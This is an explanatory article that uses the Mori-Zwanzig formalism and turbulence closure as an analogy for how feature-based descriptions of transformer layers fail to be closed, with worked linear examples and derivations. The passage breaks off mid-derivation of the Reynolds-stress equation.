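# Mori-Zwanzig memory terms and turbulence closure as models for feature-level dynamics in neural networks

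## What would it mean for a description of a network by its features to be closed?

In statistical physics, the Mori-Zwanzig formalism describes a large system through a few of its variables while accounting exactly for the effects of the rest. It takes its name from two physicists, Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig. Turbulence closure is a related problem in fluid mechanics. Engineers and weather forecasters compute the large motions of a fluid and need a model for the eddies too small to compute. Both subjects start from the fact that a partial description of a system often contains too little information to predict its own next state.

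Researchers who study the inside of neural networks seem to face a similar difficulty. They describe a network by its features, roughly the properties of the input that the network represents, and want this description to predict the rest of the computation. But networks appear to store many features in ways that overlap, so one feature interferes with the reading of another. Researchers don't yet know whether the physics of omitted variables helps with this interference.

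### State, variables and closure

The state of a system is the list of quantities that, together with the laws of motion, determines what happens next. In classical physics, the state of a glass of water containing a grain of pollen consists of the position and velocity of the grain and of every water molecule. Nobody can track all of these, so a physicist follows only the grain. The grain's position and velocity are then the resolved variables, and those of the molecules are the unresolved variables.

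A description is closed if the present values of its variables are enough to predict their next values. The full list for the glass is closed, but the short list is not, because two grains with the same position and velocity will soon move differently as different molecules strike them. A moving grain also sets the water around it in motion, and that water keeps pushing the grain for a while afterwards. The grain's past therefore helps predict its future even when its present position and velocity are known.

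A closure model approximates the effects of whatever a description leaves out. For the grain, the usual model is a drag force proportional to its velocity, plus random kicks whose strength depends on the temperature. This model predicts how far a grain will typically wander, but not the path of any particular grain. *Learning Stochastic Multiscale Models* (2025) points out that such models are limited because they contain only the resolved variables, so the modeller has to infer the small-scale effects.

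Closure depends on which variables the physicist chooses. Adding the motion of the nearby water brings the description closer to being closed, but requires many more numbers.

### A transformer's layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

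Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers communicate. At every token position there is a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, made up of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" by adding a vector to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In symbols,

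$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell),$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at all token positions after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything that the next layer computes from it.

Each layer's output $F_\ell$ is added to the stream, but $F_\ell$ is a nonlinear function. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* cautions against inferring from the addition that the network is linear. If an experimenter adds a vector to the stream partway through the network, the contributions of all later layers change nonlinearly, and the final effect need not resemble the added vector.

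The equation also implies that the complete residual stream of an ordinary transformer with fixed weights is closed from layer to layer, because the next layer depends only on $x_\ell$. Any failure of closure must therefore come from the description that a researcher substitutes for the stream. Some newer designs differ. In Attention Residuals, which *Depth Memory* (2026) covers, layers draw on a growing cache of earlier layers' representations, so the state must include the cache.

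### Features, superposition and interference

Such a description is usually built from features, but "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but this seems too broad because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". It could be a property that humans understand, but this would exclude anything a network finds that people have not. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third definition, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

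In practice, a feature is usually a direction in activation space, the space of all vectors a layer can produce, together with a strength. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender and another represents royalty.

The residual stream has few independent directions compared with the number of neurons that write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in the 2021 paper that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

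In superposition, a layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions overlap, other active features contribute to the readout of any one feature, an effect called interference or cross-talk. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

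In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off in a toy model, a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example that can be worked by hand. Three features, A, B and C, have unit-length directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. The readout of a feature is the dot product of the layer's vector with that feature's direction, and any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero.

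| Active features | Readouts of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at strength 1 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A at strength ½ | ½, −¼, −¼ | ½, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the readout is exact. When A and B are both active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer's vector is the same as when none are active, so no readout method can recover them.

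The table also shows a small failure of closure. The readout of A is ½ both when A and B are fully active and when A alone is active at half strength. The layer's vector differs between the two cases, so the next layer may respond differently, and an observer who tracks only A's readout can't predict which response will occur. The vector can be reconstructed from all three readouts together.

### Dictionaries, and why an account should predict itself

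The features of a trained network and their directions are unknown, whereas in a toy model the researcher chose the features and can look up the directions. A dictionary is a learned set of directions for writing a layer's activations as sparse sums of features. Researchers often obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that assigns a strength to each direction and rebuilds the layer's vector as the weighted sum. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many directions at once.

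In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained related dictionaries with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position, and this sparsity gives a person some chance of following the computation.

Part of the motivation is safety. Elhage and colleagues argued in the toy-models paper that a complete list of features would let researchers make claims about what a network does not do, including harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program, through a description that holds in every context.

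A closed description would need, as well as a list of features, rules that turn the features at one layer into the features at the next without going back to the original network at every step for corrections. A program has rules of this kind, which carry one step to the next and which a reader can run. Shi and colleagues do not use the word "closure", but they set out a related standard in a six-level scale of claims about features. A dictionary reaches the fourth level if the network behaves as before when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The sixth requires the feature-level account to predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

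Current feature-level descriptions fall short of closure. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with dictionary features and ran the result, their largest version chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The features therefore capture a good deal, since the vocabulary has thousands of tokens and the test left out prompts on which the original model was very confident. Still, reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) makes the broader criticism that methods of this type obtain readable circuits by abstracting away complicated computation. The computation they abstract away is a candidate for the unresolved part.

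### Three clocks

Closure concerns the step from present to next, and a neural network has several kinds of step.

On the depth clock, each time step is one layer. The input and weights stay fixed while the residual stream changes, as in the equation above.

On the sequence clock, each time step is one token. A recurrent network suits this clock best because it computes each new hidden state from the previous state and the new token. For transformers, by contrast, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) labels each residual vector by both layer and token position, and shows that every update of a running total passed along the sequence needs another attention layer. The two-layer transformers in that study had too few layers for this, and experiments confirmed that they relied on states that do not accumulate step by step.

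How much of the text an observer must know can also vary by position. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies a small transformer trained on sequences containing nested brackets. Together, the sequence's underlying task and the last three bracket characters explained almost all of the variation in the transformer's hidden state at most positions, but almost none where a bracket had to match a distant partner.

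On the training clock, each tick is one update of the weights, and the state is the weights plus any running averages that the training algorithm stores. In the toy models, training balances the benefit of representing one more feature against the interference it would cause, so interference helps determine which directions form. On the depth clock, the directions already exist, and interference disturbs the values on a particular input.

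The comparison with physics applies mainly to depth, with layers treated as time steps. Features written by one layer reach the next through a residual stream that many features share, and we must be able to use a dictionary-based description to predict the features at the next layer from those at the current one. Depth is an unusual time variable because it has few steps (GPT-3 has only 96 layers) and because each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step.

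### The proposed analogy

In a simulation of turbulent flow, the resolved variables describe the large motions of the fluid but not the small eddies, which alter the large flow by carrying momentum from place to place. The proposal is that interference affects a network's features in the way these unresolved eddies affect the large flow. When a researcher tracks a sparse set of features, overlapping directions add interference to each readout, and this interference feeds into the next layer's computation. If the analogy holds, part of the missing effect should behave like random noise and part should depend on the features' values at earlier layers. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism makes this split exact.

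No published work appears to develop this comparison in full, so the correspondence is an inference from two separate literatures. In related work, *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning* (2022) applies the formalism to neural networks, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) addresses superposition within a research programme that borrows ideas about scale from physics.

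The answer depends largely on what counts as unresolved. The nearest match to the small eddies would be features that the network uses but the dictionary lacks. The dictionary may also have the right features while the readout gets their strengths wrong, as with A and B in the table. The connections between features may be unresolved too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) showed that even with the correct features, the weights linking them include spurious connections that exist only because directions overlap. A researcher who deletes those connections to get a readable account leaves out part of what the network actually computes.

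These choices can give different answers for the same network. In the pollen case, the short description has far fewer variables than the full one, whereas a dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has dimensions. If the dictionary were complete and we knew the exact strength of every feature, we could rebuild the residual stream and compute the next layer from it. Nothing would then be unresolved, however much the features overlapped.

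## How does leaving variables out produce memory and noise?

Two linear variables are enough to show where memory and noise come from. Suppose that an observer follows $x$ but not $y$, and that the two change from one step to the next according to

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 0.2\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = -0.1\,x_t + d\,y_t.$$

At each step, $y$ keeps a fraction $d$ of its value, so old values of $y$ vanish almost at once when $d$ is near 0 and last much longer when $d$ is near 1.

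### Eliminating the hidden variable

The observer can remove $y$ without approximating anything. Applying the second equation over and over expresses $y$ through its starting value and the past values of $x$:

$$y_t = d^{\,t}y_0 - 0.1\left(x_{t-1} + d\,x_{t-2} + d^2x_{t-3} + \dots\right).$$

Putting this into the first equation gives

$$x_{t+1} = \underbrace{0.9\,x_t}_{\text{Markov term}}\; \underbrace{-\,0.02\,x_{t-1} - 0.02d\,x_{t-2} - 0.02d^2x_{t-3} - \dots}_{\text{memory}}\; + \underbrace{0.2\,d^{\,t}y_0}_{\text{noise}}.$$

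The memory weights describe how a change in $x$ affects later values of $x$ through $y$. The change alters $y$ with weight −0.1, the effect shrinks by a factor of $d$ for each step it spends in $y$, and it returns to $x$ with weight 0.2. The original pair of equations has no memory, since each step depends only on the one before. The lagged terms appear because the observer has stopped tracking $y$, which carried the effect forward.

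The noise term is also deterministic, and anyone who knew $y_0$ could compute it exactly. An observer who doesn't know $y_0$ has to assign it a probability distribution. If $y_0$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $x_0$ under that distribution, the noise is uncorrelated with $x_0$ too. Ishizaka (2026), in *Stable Reduction of Unresolved Dynamics*, derives the same three parts for linear systems of any size and stresses that removing $y$ does not justify setting $y_0$ to zero, which would be an extra assumption about the hidden state.

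The noise is uncorrelated with the initial $x$ but not with later values, because $x_1$ already contains $0.2y_0$. An observer who has recorded both $x_0$ and $x_1$ can solve for $y_0$ and predict everything that follows:

$$x_{t+1} = (0.9 + d)\,x_t - (0.9d + 0.02)\,x_{t-1}.$$

This version has no noise and needs one past value, so two successive values of $x$ form a closed description. Using past values as extra variables is called delay embedding.

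### What separation of time scales buys

A memoryless model of $x$ would be much simpler. To get one, suppose that $x$ hardly changes over the few steps for which the memory weights matter. Every past value in the memory term is then close to $x_t$, the weights add up to $-0.02/(1-d)$, and

$$x_{t+1} \approx \left(0.9 - \frac{0.02}{1-d}\right)x_t.$$

The roots of $\lambda^2 - (0.9+d)\lambda + 0.9d + 0.02 = 0$ determine the exact long-run behaviour. If the roots are real, $x$ eventually shrinks at each step to its previous value times the larger root.

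| $d$ | Exact long-run behaviour of $x$ | Memoryless factor | Share of memory weight in the first two lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shrinks by a factor of 0.874 per step | 0.878 | 99% |
| 0.5 | Shrinks by a factor of 0.841 per step | 0.860 | 75% |
| 0.8 | Oscillates while shrinking | 0.800 | 36% |

At $d = 0.1$ the hidden variable $y$ loses 90% of its value per step while $x$ loses about 13%, so $y$ settles long before $x$ changes much. The memoryless factor is therefore nearly right, though its small error compounds to about 9% over 20 steps. At $d = 0.5$ the error over the same 20 steps is 55%.

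At $d = 0.8$, no memoryless model of $x$ alone can reproduce its trajectory. The roots are a complex pair, $0.85 \pm 0.13i$, so $x$ oscillates. Starting from $x_0 = 1$ and $y_0 = 0$, $x$ falls through zero between steps 12 and 13 and reaches about −0.05 near step 18 before turning back. A rule of the form $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t$ can shrink $x$, grow it or flip its sign at every step, but it can't make $x$ pass gradually through zero and then turn back. In this example, oscillation begins once $d$ exceeds about 0.62.

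A wide gap between time scales thus reduces the memory to a correction to the Markov term and makes the noise from the unknown starting value die out quickly. After three steps, the factor multiplying $y_0$ is 0.0002 at $d = 0.1$ but 0.10 at $d = 0.8$.

How long a hidden variable's effects last matters more than how small the variable is. If a hidden variable stays at 0.001 and adds that amount to a resolved variable at each step, it will have added 1 after 1,000 steps, provided the resolved variable does not decay. Ishizaka makes the general point that a small hidden amplitude does not guarantee a small influence over long times.

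### The general equation

In a nonlinear system, it is usually impossible to solve for the hidden variables and substitute the solution, but leaving them out still produces memory. Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem Reduction, Renormalization, and Memory*, describe someone tracking three billiard balls on a crowded table. The second ball strikes the seventh, which is untracked, and the seventh later strikes the third. The third ball's motion now depends on where the second was at the earlier collision.

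The Mori-Zwanzig formalism gets around the nonlinearity by following functions of the state in place of the state itself. Let $z$ be the full state, with $dz/dt = R(z)$, and let $g$ be any quantity that can be computed from it, such as one coordinate or the centre of mass of a molecule. The evolution operator $e^{tL}$ turns $g$ into a new function of the starting state, namely the value that $g$ will have after a time $t$:

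$$(e^{tL}g)(z) = g(z(t)), \qquad L = \sum_i R_i(z)\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}.$$

This operator is linear even when $R$ is not, because the later value of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their later values. But it acts on the space of all such functions, which has infinitely many dimensions.

*Data-driven learning for the Mori–Zwanzig formalism* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with the equation $dz/dt = -z^2$. The rate of change of $z$ depends on $z^2$, that of $z^2$ depends on $z^3$, and so on indefinitely. Yet the single variable $g = e^{-1/z}$ obeys the closed linear equation $dg/dt = -g$. Well-chosen variables can remove the closure problem, but for most systems no one knows how to find a small set of them.

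The next ingredient is the projection operator $P$, which replaces any quantity by its best estimate from the resolved variables. Its complement $Q = 1 - P$ keeps the remainder. Splitting the rate of change of a resolved variable $g$ with these two gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{tL}g = e^{tL}PLg + e^{tL}QLg.$$

The $P$ part depends only on the present values of the resolved variables. The $Q$ part still involves the whole system, and the Dyson identity divides it further:

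$$e^{tL} = e^{tQL} + \int_0^t e^{(t-s)L}\,PL\,e^{sQL}\,ds.$$

The derivative of $e^{(t-s)L}e^{sQL}$ with respect to $s$ is $e^{(t-s)L}(-L + QL)e^{sQL} = -e^{(t-s)L}PLe^{sQL}$. Integrating from $0$ to $t$ gives the identity.

The new operator $e^{tQL}$ describes the orthogonal dynamics, an artificial evolution in which, at every instant, one subtracts whatever the resolved variables could have predicted. Applying the identity to $QLg$ produces the generalised Langevin equation:

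$$\frac{d}{dt}g(t) = \underbrace{e^{tL}PLg}_{\text{Markov term}} + \underbrace{\int_0^t e^{(t-s)L}\,PL\,F(s)\,ds}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{F(t)}_{\text{noise}}, \qquad F(t) = e^{tQL}QLg.$$

$F(t)$ is the orthogonal noise. It starts as the part of the rate of change that the resolved variables don't explain. The orthogonal dynamics keep removing any predictable part, so $F(t)$ stays uncorrelated with the initial resolved variables. In the two-variable example, $F(t) = 0.2d^{\,t}y_0$.

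The memory term adds up what the orthogonal dynamics remove. At each instant, part of the hidden influence $F(s)$ becomes predictable from the resolved variables. $PL$ extracts that part, and $e^{(t-s)L}$ evaluates it at the values the resolved variables had at the earlier time $t-s$.

Chorin and Stinis emphasise that the equation is an identity. Its memory and noise terms follow from the derivation rather than from a modelling choice, so dropping them and keeping only the averaged equation requires justification.

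### Mori's projection and Zwanzig's

"Best estimate" has more than one meaning, and Mori and Zwanzig chose differently. Mori's projection is a linear regression on the resolved variables:

$$Pf = \langle f\,g^T\rangle\,\langle g\,g^T\rangle^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is now the list of resolved variables and the angle brackets denote an average over a chosen distribution of states. Zwanzig's projection is the conditional expectation $Pf = E[f \mid g]$, the average of $f$ over all states that share the same resolved values. It is the best estimate by any function of those values, straight-line or curved.

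The choice of projection can produce memory and noise even when no variable is left out. Suppose a single variable follows $dx/dt = -x^3$, with starting values drawn from a standard normal distribution. Zwanzig's projection leaves $-x^3$ unchanged, so the Markov term is the whole equation and there is no memory or noise. Mori's projection replaces $-x^3$ with its best linear fit, $-3x$. The remainder, $3x - x^3$, becomes the initial noise and generates a memory term. This initial noise is uncorrelated with $x$, as the formalism guarantees, but $x$ determines it completely.

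Modellers usually treat the random force as Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve. *Generalized Langevin Equation with a Non-Linear Potential of Mean Force* (2022) identifies this as a basic weakness of Mori's scheme for nonlinear systems, because the random force then has to include the whole nonlinear remainder, which a linear equation cannot capture.

Zwanzig's projection moves the nonlinearity into the Markov term. For molecules, this term becomes the average force on the resolved particles at their current positions (*Machine learning memory kernels as closure for non-Markovian stochastic processes*, 2019). But the projection also makes the memory more complicated. Mori's kernel depends only on the time lag, while the kernel in *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2018), which uses a conditional expectation, also depends on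 the resolved state.

There are many options in between. Chorin, Hald and Kupferman note in *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction* that one can regress on the resolved variables plus any number of extra functions of them. *Comparison of different exact generalized Langevin equations* (2026) describes several projections for the same observable, including ones built from its velocity and its kinetic energy. Each gives a different exact equation for the same motion.

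The weights also depend on the chosen distribution of starting states. In the two-variable example with $d = 0.5$, the Markov weight was 0.9 and the first memory weight was −0.02 when $x_0$ and $y_0$ were assumed to be uncorrelated. If $y_0$ is instead scattered around $-0.25x_0$, then $x_0$ partly predicts $y_0$, and Mori's projection gives a Markov weight of 0.85 and a first memory weight of −0.0025, one eighth as large as before. If $y_0$ is scattered around $-0.293x_0$, the memory vanishes and the Markov weight is 0.841, the exact long-run rate from the table.

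The trajectories are the same in all three cases, so the size of the memory or noise term depends on the projection and the distribution as well as the system. A large term does not by itself show that the list of variables leaves out something important.

### The relation between memory and noise

In the pollen example, collisions with water molecules cause both the drag on the grain and its random kicks, so the two should be linked. With Mori's projection the memory term has the form $-\int_0^t K(s)\,g(t-s)\,ds$, and the link is

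$$K(s) = \langle F(s)\,F(0)^T\rangle\,\langle g\,g^T\rangle^{-1}.$$

The memory kernel at lag $s$ equals the correlation between noise values a time $s$ apart, divided by the variance of the resolved variables. Physicists call this the second fluctuation-dissipation theorem. If the noise is white, meaning uncorrelated between any two different times, the kernel is a single spike at zero lag, so a model that combines a long memory with white noise violates the theorem.

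The derivation assumes stationarity, meaning that the distribution used for averaging does not change as the system evolves. Computing the memory term requires the average of $LF(s)$ times $g$. Under a stationary distribution, the average of a product stays constant in time, so $\langle (LF)\,g\rangle + \langle F\,(Lg)\rangle = 0$. The required average is therefore minus the correlation of $F(s)$ with $Lg$. Since $F(s)$ is uncorrelated with the resolved variables, only the part of $Lg$ that they do not explain contributes, and that part is $F(0)$.

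Without stationarity the relation can fail. In the two-variable example, both variables shrink towards zero, so no distribution with any spread is stationary. The memory weights are $-0.02d^{\,k}$, and the covariance between the first noise value and the one $k$ steps later is $0.04d^{\,k}$ times the variance of $y_0$. Both fade at the same rate because both effects persist through $y$. But doubling the assumed variance of $y_0$ doubles the noise covariance without changing the memory weights.

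Stationarity does not require thermal equilibrium. Lin and colleagues show that the relation holds even in a system with no conserved energy, if the averages run along one long trajectory and the observables stay bounded. The relation depends on the projection, and *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* (2026) derives it from Mori's. If the projection is a conditional expectation instead, the kernel involves a covariance of the noise at each fixed resolved state. Conversely, according to *The second fluctuation-dissipation theorem for the generalized Langevin equation* (2025), solutions of the equation are stationary only if the random force satisfies a relation of this type.

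### Exact, but no easier to solve

The generalised Langevin equation holds for any choice of resolved variables, which suggests that writing it down doesn't make the system easier to solve. The difficulty is now in computing $F(t)$, which requires solving the orthogonal dynamics. These involve every hidden variable, and Lin and colleagues judge solving them to be as hard as solving the full system. According to the lecture notes *Projection Operator The Mori-Zwanzig method of projection operators* (2025), the exact relations become usable equations only if the memory is already known explicitly.

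Chorin and colleagues found that estimating the memory kernel for a system of only four variables took about as much computation as solving the full system many times and averaging the results. But the kernel did not depend on the starting values, so they could reuse it for any others with almost no extra computation.

The memory kernel is a correlation function for a system of only the hidden variables, so one can project again to get a second kernel, then a third, and so on, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Zha and Jin (2026), in *Dynamical theory of the East model. I*, follow this hierarchy in a simple model of glass. The model is a row of sites that each hold a 0 or a 1, and a site can change only while its right-hand neighbour holds a 1. At low temperatures the 1s are rare, so change becomes extremely slow.

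Nobody has solved the hierarchy exactly, so theorists cut it off after one or two levels and guess the rest. The results agree reasonably well with simulations at moderate temperatures, but every version fails at low temperatures. A standard closure wrongly predicts that the system freezes at some temperature above zero. Another, built from blocks of neighbouring sites, avoids this error but leaves out the slowest changes. The memory in this model comes from processes on a range of time scales, so there is no natural level at which to stop.

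### Approximations and when they work

Practical methods replace the orthogonal dynamics with something simpler. Most commonly, they assume delta-correlated memory, which makes the kernel a spike at zero lag and the noise white. The equation then reduces to ordinary drag plus random kicks, as in the usual pollen grain model. The assumption is justified if the hidden variables change much faster than the resolved ones, like $y$ at $d = 0.1$. Chorin and Stinis complain that many authors adopt it without saying so, decades after Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright's simulations showed long memory in a typical physical system.

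A less drastic method keeps an extended memory but computes it with the ordinary dynamics instead of the orthogonal dynamics, replacing $e^{sQL}$ with $e^{sL}$. The error in the memory term grows as $t^3$ at early times. The method works when the relevant correlations decay before this error becomes large.

The t-model is for the opposite case, in which memory fades slowly. It assumes that the expression inside the memory integral keeps the value it has at $s = 0$, so the integral becomes that value multiplied by the elapsed time:

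$$\int_0^t e^{(t-s)L}\,PL\,e^{sQL}QLg\,ds \;\approx\; t\,e^{tL}PLQLg.$$

The error grows as $t^2$. Applying the same idea to the two-variable example replaces the memory sum with $-0.02\,t\,x_t$. With $d = 0.8$, $x_0 = 1$ and $y_0 = 0$, the exact memory term at step 3 is −0.043 and the approximation gives −0.041. By step 10, $x$ has changed so much that the approximation gives −0.018 when the exact term is −0.034. With $d = 0.1$, the approximation is already more than twice the exact value at step 3, because most of the memory it counts has decayed.

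Chorin and Stinis describe a nonlinear test of the t-model with two coupled oscillators. The first has position $q_1$ and momentum $p_1$, and its equations are

$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = p_1, \qquad \frac{dp_1}{dt} = -q_1(1 + q_2^2),$$

where $q_2$ is the position of the second, hidden oscillator. At a temperature of 1 the average of $q_2^2$ for a given $q_1$ is $1/(1+q_1^2)$. Substituting this average gives a memoryless model that is accurate at first but oscillates forever. The true average over all hidden starting states dies away, because knowing where the first oscillator started is worth less and less as time passes. The t-model adds the term

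$$-\,2t\,\frac{q_1^2\,p_1}{(1+q_1^2)^2}$$

to the equation for $p_1$. This acts as friction and makes the predicted average decay as it should. One further approximation goes into this result, since it replaces the average of a nonlinear function with the function of the average.

Chorin and Stinis knew of no effective general method for cases between short memory and long memory. Other simplifications require other conditions. For example, *Renormalized reduced models for singular PDEs* (2011) simplifies the memory term when the operators $PL$ and $QL$ nearly commute, so that the order in which they act hardly matters.

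Finite memory is the most direct alternative. The modeller keeps only the most recent part of the kernel and estimates it from data. This works if the kernel is negligible beyond the cutoff. In the two-variable example, two lags capture 99% of the memory weight at $d = 0.1$, but ten lags capture only 89% at $d = 0.8$.

### Discrete steps and measuring the memory

For data recorded at intervals, or for a system that moves in steps to begin with, there is a discrete version of the equation:

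$$g_{t+1} = \Omega_0\,g_t + \Omega_1\,g_{t-1} + \Omega_2\,g_{t-2} + \dots + \Omega_t\,g_0 + W_t.$$

$\Omega_0$ is the Markov term, the other $\Omega_k$ are memory weights (matrices if there are several resolved variables), and $W_t$ is the noise. If $T$ is the operator that advances any quantity by one step, then

$$\Omega_k\,g = PT(QT)^k g, \qquad W_t = (QT)^{t+1}g.$$

These formulas reproduce the opening example. Advancing $x$ by one step gives $0.9x + 0.2y$. Because $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated, $P$ keeps $0.9x$ and $Q$ keeps $0.2y$. Advancing $0.2y$ gives $-0.02x + 0.2d\,y$, and $P$ keeps $-0.02x$, so the first memory weight is $-0.02$. Each further round multiplies the weight by $d$. If $QTg = 0$, the resolved variables fully determine their own next values and all the memory weights vanish, as *Arbitrarily accurate, nonparametric coarse graining with Markov renewal processes* (2023)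 shows for its own version of the formula.

With Mori's projection, the weights can be computed from recordings of the resolved variables alone. Let $C_k = \langle g_k\,g_0^T\rangle$ be the correlation between the resolved variables and their values $k$ steps earlier. Multiplying the discrete equation by $g_0^T$ and averaging eliminates the noise, which is uncorrelated with $g_0$. The remaining equations can be solved one at a time:

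$$\Omega_0 = C_1C_0^{-1}, \qquad \Omega_k = \Big(C_{k+1} - \sum_{\ell=0}^{k-1}\Omega_\ell\,C_{k-\ell}\Big)C_0^{-1}.$$

The Markov term is an ordinary regression of the next values on the present ones. Each memory weight accounts for the correlation that the previous weights fail to explain. In the two-variable example with $d = 0.5$, averaging over many runs with uncorrelated starting values and $C_0 = 1$ gives $C_1 = 0.9$, $C_2 = 0.79$ and $C_3 = 0.683$. The recursion then gives the correct weights without using $y$: $\Omega_0 = 0.9$, $\Omega_1 = 0.79 - 0.81 = -0.02$ and $\Omega_2 = 0.683 - 0.711 + 0.018 = -0.01$.

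Lin and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz '96 system, a ring of variables that interact with their neighbours and behave chaotically. They simulated 20 variables, treated four as resolved and recorded those four 10 million times. The memory kernels had irregular shapes that a modeller would be unlikely to guess, and lasted longer than the system's Lyapunov time, over which small errors grow about 2.7-fold, before fading to zero. The noise had the correlations that the fluctuation-dissipation relation requires, which is a demanding check on the calculation. Predictions that used the memory were more accurate than those from the regression $\Omega_0$ alone.

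How effects divide between the Markov and memory terms depends on the length of the time step. Lin and colleagues found that the discrete Markov term $\Omega_0$ gave one resolved variable a weight of 0.294 on its own value 0.3 time units earlier. Extending the continuous-time Markov term over the same interval would give a weight of 0.976. The difference comes from memory that acts within the step, which a discrete model includes in its Markov term.

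Using longer steps is therefore one way to avoid modelling memory, but it loses detail in time. Modelling the memory allows shorter steps. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) reviews two molecular test problems in which including memory gave accurate results with steps about a tenth as long as those needed without it. When the memory fades quickly, most of the improvement comes from the first memory term.

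Neural networks can replace linear regression here. *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (de Wit, Gabbana and colleagues, 2026) uses them to model particles carried by a turbulent fluid. The model combines delay embedding with five memory terms, spaced at doubling intervals to cover a wide range of time scales. A memoryless network with the same number of weights did worse.

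The recursion assumes that the same rule applies at every step. When the rule changes from step to step, as it does between a transformer's layers, one can still eliminate the hidden variables, but each memory weight depends on the step as well as the lag. The correlations then have to come from many separate runs, because averaging along a single trajectory would mix different rules.

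## How do turbulence models close the averaged equations, and how far can they be trusted?

Engineers want the average lift and drag on an aircraft wing and rarely need to track every eddy around it, so they try to compute the average flow directly. But the equations of motion contain products of velocities, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose the velocity at some point is 1 or 3 with equal chance. Its mean is 2, and the square of the mean is 4, but the mean of the square is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The difference of 1 is the variance, which can't be computed from the mean alone, since a velocity that stays at 2 has the same mean and no variance.

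### The Reynolds-averaged equations

An incompressible fluid obeys the Navier-Stokes equations,

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial (u_i u_j)}{\partial x_j} = \nu\nabla^2 u_i - \frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the velocity in direction $i$, $p$ the pressure, $\rho$ the density and $\nu$ the viscosity. A repeated index means a sum over the three directions, and $\nabla^2$ stands for the sum of the second derivatives in those directions. The second term describes how the flow carries its own momentum, and it contains the troublesome product.

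Now imagine repeating the same flow many times and averaging over the repetitions. Each velocity splits into a mean $U_i$ and a fluctuation $u_i'$ that averages to zero. Cross terms such as $U_i\langle u_j'\rangle$ vanish, so $\langle u_iu_j\rangle = U_iU_j + \langle u_i'u_j'\rangle$, and the averaged equation is

$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial (U_i U_j)}{\partial x_j} = \nu\nabla^2 U_i - \frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial \langle p\rangle}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \tau_{ij}}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \tau_{ij} = \langle u_i'u_j'\rangle.$$

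This looks like the original equation for the mean flow, except for the last term. In that term, $\tau_{ij}$ is the Reynolds stress, which describes the momentum that fluctuations carry from place to place. It has six independent components at every point. Near a wall, for example, fluid moving away from the wall usually comes from a slower layer, and fluid moving towards it comes from a faster one. This exchange brings momentum towards the wall, even though the fluctuations average to zero.

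One could try to calculate the Reynolds stress from an equation of its own. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original gives an equation for $u_i'$. Multiplying this by $u_j'$, adding the same expression with $i$ and $j$ swapped, and averaging gives

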